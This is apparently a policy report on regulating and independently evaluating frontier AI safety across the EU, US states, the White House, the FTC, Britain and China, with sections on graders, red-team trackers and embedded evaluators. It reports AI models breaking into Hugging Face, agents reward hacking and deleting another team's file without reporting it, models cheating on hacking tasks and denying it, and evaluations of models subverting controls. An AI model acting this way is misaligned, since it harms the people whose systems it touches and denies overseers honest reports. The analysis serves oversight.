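The public may see only summaries of the first two documents, or nothing if publication isn't needed to manage the risk, so the AI Office can know much more than a customer. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gave no refusal rate below which the company would have held the model back. The Code doesn't set a minimum rate either, but signatories have to explain to a regulator how they decide that their safeguards are good enough.

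OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but it still has to comply with the Act.

### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists its four main powers. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it where necessary (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release and restrict access to them, and that the maximum fine is 3% of global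 turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million.

Even so, a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model. The Commission has to find a problem and act on it, and its unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

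The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, who represents model providers, reports that providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their duties under Article 55. He describes the supervision before August as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

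Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, wants the office to be more assertive. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, he complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. A faster report would have made little difference, because OpenAI went public within a day of connecting its models to the break-in. The power to demand documents could have helped more, because a regulator with OpenAI's internal records might have found the warning the company missed in May well before the company disclosed it.

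### Two state laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of its duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments and describes how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and they may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

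SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come about in one of a few ways, such as help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law doesn't cover ordinary fraud or sexual deepfakes. It probably also doesn't cover the homemade bomb that US Government Accountability Office investigators got chatbots to help plan in spring 2026, after the law took effect.

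Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require actual injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it fitted the fourth category, and whether it did is open to dispute.

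California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. This is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue, but a finding that it broke its own safety rules could drive customers away. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require for a model so good at hacking. OpenAI denied this and called the framework's wording ambiguous. Before SB 53 took effect in 2026, a company that departed from its framework broke only a promise. But OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence itself, and vague wording makes a violation harder to prove.

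New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is similar to California's SB 53, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and raises fines to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an office to oversee developers. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version follows California's law more closely, dropping that ban and leaving rules about developers' processes.

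### A White House accord without penalties

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). The one-page document sets out "four layers of controls and auditing". These include outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amazon and Microsoft, which made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, are not among the six signatories.

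The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies and a White House task force agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Bring in an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for technical controls |
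| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent committee of the board to check that the company is complying |

The auditors could start a month before there are any standards to audit against. Each company also sets its own standards, so it could choose undemanding ones and pass. The auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor with full access could still learn a lot, such as whether the classifiers described in a system card were running. How useful this is to outsiders depends on whether the auditor can publish its findings and whether the company can replace an auditor it dislikes.

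The pledges are voluntary, so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. But the accord refers to future "laws or regulations", as Basu points out, so tougher rules could follow. The task force went further on incidents in October. After what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, it announced that all AI companies must report incidents immediately and fix them, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

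### When a safety claim can break the law

Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair of the task force, also runs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers. The Associated Press article *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) cites a New York Post report that the investigation had been under way for months.

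On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which work like subpoenas. A source told Curi that each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguarding practices, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency also plans to make top executives testify.

No federal statute requires a chatbot to have classifiers. But the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and a false claim about safety can be deceptive. The FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead a customer acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what the customer did. It doesn't have to show that the company meant to deceive. The agency also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. This is presumably why it wants the marketing materials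 as well as the safety records, since it can compare the two.

Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot blocks 99% of requests for help with fraud. In the company's tests, the chatbot blocked 99% of single requests but only 60% of those made in longer conversations. A school considering the chatbot would probably assume that the 99% figure covers ordinary use, and might choose another product if it knew about the 60%. The advertisement could therefore be deceptive even though the 99% figure came from a real test.

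The FTC has already used this idea against a smaller AI company, Workado. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98% accurate when the tool was 53% accurate on general text in testing. Workado agreed to an order that bars such claims unless the company has evidence for them. Proving a similar case about a safeguard would be harder, because the failure rate depends heavily on who is attacking and how hard they try.

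Deception law can also discourage disclosure, because a company that makes no safety claims is harder to accuse of a false one. If the FTC punishes inaccurate system cards, some developers may publish shorter and vaguer ones. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring large developers to publish their risk assessments and by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Deception law also fits misuse poorly because the victims are often not customers. A hospital attacked with ransomware that a chatbot helped write, for example, didn't rely on the chatbot company's claims. The FTC could call weak safeguards unfair rather than deceptive, but it would then have to show substantial injury that people couldn't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits didn't outweigh.

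State officials and families are using similar arguments in court. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day the FTC sent its demands, alleging that the company had misled users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. An older case centers on a dispute about testing. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, allege that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's planned safety testing from months to one week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says it tested the model thoroughly. A lawsuit like this can force a company to hand over internal test records and its employees to answer questions under oath, which few regulators have done. But it starts only after somebody has been hurt, and the evidence may stay secret if the parties settle.

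### Britain tests models but can't insist on it

Britain has some of the world's most experienced government testers but no law on advanced models. According to *AI safety*, a briefing for members of Parliament (Rough, 2026), the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but hasn't introduced it. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make some rules on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but they had not used that power by October.

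The summer's incidents increased pressure on the government. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked it whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the break-in at Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told another committee on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

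The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI security risks on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). Five weeks later, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements.

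Four of the gaps concern evidence. The British government has no statutory power to get access to a model, nobody independently verifies developers' safety claims, developers don't have to prove that a model is safe before release, and they don't have to report incidents. Three more gaps concern control. Britain hasn't defined which harms and risks are acceptable, has too few controls on models that companies are still training or using internally, and has no power to restrict or halt a release. The remaining gaps are weak safeguards for irreversible releases (such as open weights), poor redress for people who are harmed, and too little protection for whistleblowers.

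The committee warned that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. Pre-release access had already been a problem in September, when the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

The voluntary approach still has some merit. The institute got early access to many models without any legal power, partly because developers find its testers useful. A company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law requires. But legal powers and voluntary cooperation can work together, as they do in taxation, where inspectors have legal powers and still rely on most people to cooperate. A reserve power to demand access would matter only when a company refused.

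Jurisdiction is a harder problem for Britain because most leading developers are based in the United States and China. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, as the EU has done for its own market, but a developer might then leave Britain out of a launch. The committee recommended combining several approaches, including targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention on AI safety.

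### China checks the service before the public gets it

China is the only one of these jurisdictions that routinely checks a chatbot's safeguards before the public can use it. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice this covers most general chatbots. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

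China's technical standard *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published in February 2024, sets pass marks, which are rare in Western rules. The developer must draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The developer must also test the model on at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. China therefore limits unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers, which neither the EU nor California does.

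The developer submits its assessment, list of blocked keywords and test questions when it registers. Officials can also inspect a service and require the developer to explain its training data and algorithms. If the evidence is poor, they can refuse registration, order corrections or suspend the service.

These are much stronger powers than any Western regulator has over a model's release, but they serve a different purpose. The first category on the standard's list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes political speech that other countries protect. The pass marks are also a weak defence against serious misuse. A model could answer 15 of the 300 questions it is supposed to refuse and still pass. The questions don't have to resemble a determined attacker's, so a model that passes could still fail the first time someone tries a jailbreak.

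The system also protects only people who use registered services. Someone abroad who downloads a Chinese open-weight model can run it without the keyword filters and other controls that those services must have.

### Safer models or more documents?

Anthropic supported SB 53 before it passed, arguing that the law would require what careful companies already did and keep developers from disclosing less as competition grew. OpenAI worried more about conflicting state rules and asked California to treat a company as compliant if it had accepted similar duties under the EU's Code or a federal agreement. Both positions rest on the assumption that leading developers already do most of what these laws require. This makes the laws easy to obey, but it also suggests that they change little at the companies that were already the most careful.

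Process rules are easier to defend when nobody knows which safeguards work best. If a law in 2023 had required models to refuse dangerous questions, it could have blocked the later move to safe completion. A duty to assess and reduce risk can stay the same while the methods change. A duty to report incidents can also make companies disclose information they would rather withhold. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had hacked real systems, but only after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. A clear legal duty would apply whether or not a rival had disclosed first.

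The critics' best evidence comes from Europe, where X filed the annual risk reports that the Digital Services Act requires. None of the reports mentioned Grok, and the law did not prevent the flood of sexualised images.

Anthropic's change to its framework shows how little a process rule may constrain a company. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic removed its binding commitment to pause. The law allows a company to weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public could see and debate the change, but California had no grounds to stop it. A company with a strict framework also takes a greater legal risk than one with a vague framework because it has more commitments it could break, which could encourage developers to promise less over time.

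Fixed numerical standards, such as China's pass marks, don't necessarily avoid the problem, because a developer can train a model to do well on a known set of questions without making it much harder to misuse. A better numerical rule would set how much expert effort safeguards must withstand and require independent testers to measure it on the product customers use. That number would still need frequent revision as attackers improved.

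On this evidence, process rules are worth having but weak alone. They help most when somebody outside the company can check the documents against the system and act on a bad result. The EU comes closest to this on paper, because the AI Office can demand the records, test the model and restrict its sale. Whether it uses those powers against a leading developer will matter more than how many reports it collects. California can punish a company for ignoring its own framework, but not for writing a poor one. The White House accord provides for auditors but no penalties, and Britain's skilled testers can examine a model only when invited.

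| Regime | Parts of the package it requires | Evidence the authority can demand | What it can do if the evidence is poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for systemic-risk models | Documents, answers to questions and access to the model | Order changes, restrict or withdraw the model, or fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
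| California, SB 53 | A published framework that the company follows, a report with each new model, and incident reports | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Seek up to $1 million per violation in court |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Incident reports within 72 hours | Seek up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
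| White House accord | Safety teams, outside auditors, internal standards and board review, all voluntary | Nothing by law | Criticise the company or propose a law |
| US Federal Trade Commission | No particular safeguard, but safety claims must be truthful and have a reasonable basis | Internal documents and sworn testimony | Sue, or agree an order whose breach can bring penalties |
| United Kingdom | None by law for advanced models; testing is voluntary | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Advise the developer, with no power to stop a release |
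| China | Security assessment, content controls and registration for public services | Test results, test questions, keyword lists and details of training data | Refuse registration, order corrections or suspend the service |

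## How do independent evaluators judge the package?

Few regulators yet have the staff or access to check a developer's documents against its system, so much of this work falls to nonprofits, academics and small companies. Some grade developers on public evidence, and some score the wording of developers' safety frameworks. Others test finished products by attacking them, or work inside a company with its staff. These evaluators see different evidence, so they can judge the same company very differently.

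### Grades from public evidence

Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff first gathered system cards, policies, news reports and benchmark scores up to 3 June. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five of the nine answered.

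The experts graded the domains closest to their own fields and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute converted their letter grades to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on), averaged the grades in each domain, and averaged the six domain scores. The table gives the overall result and the results for the three domains most closely related to misuse.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
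|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The institute seems to round down, so OpenAI's 2.28 just misses the 2.3 needed for a C+, although the text of the index calls it a C+ anyway. The choice of domains matters more than the rounding. One of the six is existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future AI that could match or exceed human abilities, and no company got more than a D+ for it. A reader who cares only about misuse could leave it out. If Anthropic's D+ is worth about 1.5 points, its average over the other five domains is:

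(6 × 2.66 − 1.5) / 5 ≈ 2.9

That is a B-. The same change would raise OpenAI to a C+ and leave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the same order.

The reviewers gave little credit for good scores on public safety benchmarks, which they saw as a sign of "basic functionality". They put more weight on harm that had already happened. xAI failed the current-harms domain after the Grok image scandal, and reviewers also counted the Adam Raine lawsuit against OpenAI. But this domain also covers privacy, watermarks and military work, so a company's grade reflects more than how well it prevents misuse.

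The reviewers found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. They also reported that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models selected for the index. That finding applies only to the selected models, and Anthropic had already described a trial in which biologists used Claude Mythos Preview.

The method's main weakness is that the institute has to assume official reports are true. The institute also acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A company with excellent classifiers and a two-page system card might get much the same grade as one with no classifiers.

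### Scores for written promises

Evaluators can judge safety frameworks more precisely because the full documents are public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gives a score, the passage that supports it, the reasoning and a suggested improvement. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

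Under the criteria, a framework should ideally set two measurable conditions, one for when safeguards are required and one for how well they must work. For example, a hypothetical framework might require that if a model beats most virologists on a set test, its safeguards must withstand 40 hours of expert attack before release. An outsider could check both conditions. Real frameworks tend to define the first with words such as "severe" or "acceptable", and for the second they often promise to develop safeguards without specifying them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without such foundations, companies may be unable to show that their safeguards are well matched to the risk.

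| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for a company that copied the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks, including safeguards against misuse | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column is the most useful part of the study. A company could score three times the median just by adopting promises that its competitors have already made, although the researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. The gap between the median and that achievable score is widest in governance, where no new science is needed. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in any detail an executive in charge of risk.

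The researchers scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether the company kept it, so a company could score well by promising a filter that it never switched on. The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34%, for example, is for a framework that it rewrote two months after the study.

### Attacking the finished product

Gray Swan, a security startup, tests the models themselves. On 1 December 2026 it launched a public record of its results, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Much of the news coverage was about one benchmark, which measures how often AI agents cheat.

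*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test for cheating with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. Cheating here means reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. In one scenario, Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. Tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected also count as cheating.

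The seven models that cheated least were all from OpenAI or Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

None of these figures measures resistance to misuse, because the user in the test wants honest work and any misbehavior comes from the model. A model that always did what its user intended would score a perfect 0%, but it would also help any criminal who asked. Conversely, a model that often cheats on coding tasks might still refuse every question about nerve agents.

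Cheating matters indirectly because it makes a model's test results harder to trust. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models in a UK AISI study had cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. The UK tasks and models were different, but a headline like this can make a low rate sound much worse, because over enough runs even a model with a cheating rate of 0.8% would count as one that cheated.

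Gray Swan measures misuse separately, by trying to jailbreak models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. For three models released in November it lists all three results:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated | Chance that one attack gets chemical weapons help | Chance that one attack gets biological weapons help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
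| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The models rank in the same order in all three columns, but three models, two of them from one company, are too few to establish a pattern. The differences in the misuse columns are larger than they look. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 49 tries for an even chance of getting chemical weapons help from Astra and about 12 from Neon. These figures leave out the effect of account bans.

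Gray Swan also runs public competitions to collect new attacks. In one that ended on 27 November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, about 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them succeeded at all, averaging 133 breaks each. The 2.8% rate therefore probably overstates what a casual user could do and understates the danger from a skilled attacker.

A major advantage of outside testing is that a company can't improve its score by writing a better document. Gray Swan also keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them, though this makes it harder for other researchers to check the quality of the questions.

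### Working inside the company

Outside testers usually get a nearly finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in arose earlier in development. It also argues that much of the risk depends on company procedures that testing the model alone can't reveal, such as whether monitors cover every place where the company runs the model.

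An evaluator's access can vary widely even with the same company, as METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows. For a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), the evaluators had ten business days of access through the developer interface, but they relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. For the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, METR staff had only Anthropic's internal risk report for August.

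That review concerned harm from the models' own misbehaviour, not misuse by customers. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

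The reason for a low risk rating can matter more than the rating itself. Strong safeguards might also keep a more capable successor safe, but if a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, the rating could no longer hold for the next release.

Anthropic has since announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it has begun to give METR staff employee-like access and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, and Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that the company can't veto what they publish.

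OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

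| Review | What the evaluators can use | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 | Company data, an interview and ten business days of model access | Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final text |
| METR's October review of the risk report | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither |
| METR inside Anthropic | Internal tools, staff interviews and non-public data | Anthropic can redact but not veto, and METR can disclose that it did |
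| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay, and Apollo can explain the limits on its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests | OpenAI can redact and ask for a delay |

OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI ran it voluntarily.

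So far, most of this work concerns how models behave when nobody is trying to misuse them. An evaluator with the same access could also check two things that outsiders without that access cannot measure: how often classifiers miss known attacks in real traffic, and how many banned customers return under another name.

### What readers lose to redaction

METR's most detailed work at Anthropic examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent over eleven weeks on it and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free access to its models.

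In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, and probably serious for a report on how to speed up AI research. But the company could redact anything non-public, which includes nearly everything an inside evaluator learns. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know roughly what is missing.

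*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, and the differences suggest what access can add. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet" a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public version alone would have had little reason to suspect.

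Preparing for an outside review can also uncover incidents before the reviewers read anything. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was collecting transcripts to share with METR when it came across the ones that revealed its fourth break-in.

### Levels of assurance

The word "audit" could describe any of these arrangements, from ten days with a model to several months in the office. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Miles Brundage and colleagues define an audit as outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and an assessment of its practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. To distinguish between kinds of audit, they propose four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a particular system (AAL-1) to continuous verification that should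 hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor (AAL-4).

Suppose a developer claims its classifiers stop 99% of requests for help with ransomware. An auditor with modest access could read the test report and question the staff who wrote it. One with more access could rerun the test on the live system with new requests. But the developer might switch on stricter classifiers whenever the auditor was watching. To catch that, the auditor would need to draw its own random samples from real traffic over a long period and verify that the logs were complete. Each step would cost more and expose more private conversations, so the most demanding audit makes sense only where a false claim could do very serious harm.

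By this standard, the October review of Anthropic's risk report was limited, since the reviewers worked from one document that the company wrote. Outside staff who stay at a company for months can get closer to continuous verification, but not if the company decides which systems they may examine. The audits that the White House accord requires by the end of December could be at any level on the scale, and a company that announces an audit without naming its level tells the public very little.

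### One company, several verdicts

The results of the different methods agree most clearly for xAI. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave it a failing grade, Grok 4.7 cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs, and FAR.AI had jailbroken an earlier Grok model for less than $300. These evaluators separately found weaknesses in the documents, the agent's behaviour and the safeguards, so a flaw in one method is unlikely to explain the results.

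Anthropic gets the best grade from the institute and the best framework score from Stelling and colleagues. These two results are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Stelling and colleagues did their study at SaferAI, and the institute used SaferAI's indicators for its frameworks domain and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied.

The sharpest disagreement is also about Anthropic. The institute praised its "solid evaluations" of misalignment and its transparency, while METR's staff, who had read the private risk report, found the evidence far from adequate. Both can be right because the institute compared Anthropic with other companies, whereas METR asked whether the evidence supported a particular conclusion.

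Google received a single C as a company, but Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 63%, so customers can't use the grade to decide which model to trust. OpenAI received the highest marks for risk assessment, partly for its broad use of outside testers. But it told the institute that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, which supports Apollo Research's argument for giving evaluators earlier access.

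### Can the graders be trusted?

Critics of the index can point out that the institute has a policy agenda. Two of the indicators have little to do with whether a chatbot will help a fraudster. One is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. The other is whether the company answered the institute's survey.

However, these two indicators have little effect on the grades. They are among ten indicators in one of six domains, so they would make up a thirtieth of the total if reviewers weighted the ten equally. Going from the worst mark to an A on both would then add about 0.13 points, while Anthropic leads xAI by 2.01. The choice of reviewers is harder to assess. The institute selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't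 tell whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade. Publishing the individual grades without names would help readers check this.

Another fair objection is that these methods reward documents more than results. xAI got a D for its safety framework and an F for what its product did, so the average of the two is higher than the outcome alone would justify. Companies without a framework still got a little credit for signing safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic". Stelling and colleagues defend scoring the text because a specific promise lets outsiders notice when a company weakens or breaks it. They are right, but someone has to check the promise later. A customer choosing a model today would learn more from a test of how easily its safeguards break.

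The most serious objection is to evaluators who depend on the company for access. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that it shares a research centre with some AI lab staff. Gyges thinks a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw. The staffing figures support part of this complaint, since two and a half people for eleven weeks is only about half a year's work for one person.

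METR's record is the best evidence that it is not afraid to offend the companies it evaluates. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and published both its original review and an updated one. It also sharply criticised the August report. Anthropic rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

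But even an honest evaluator may have access only as long as the company allows it. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the law requires those supervisors to be there, and a bank can't end their access after a bad report. If a regulator such as the EU's AI Office chose the evaluators and guaranteed their access, a company could still ask to redact real secrets, but it would have to persuade someone outside the company.
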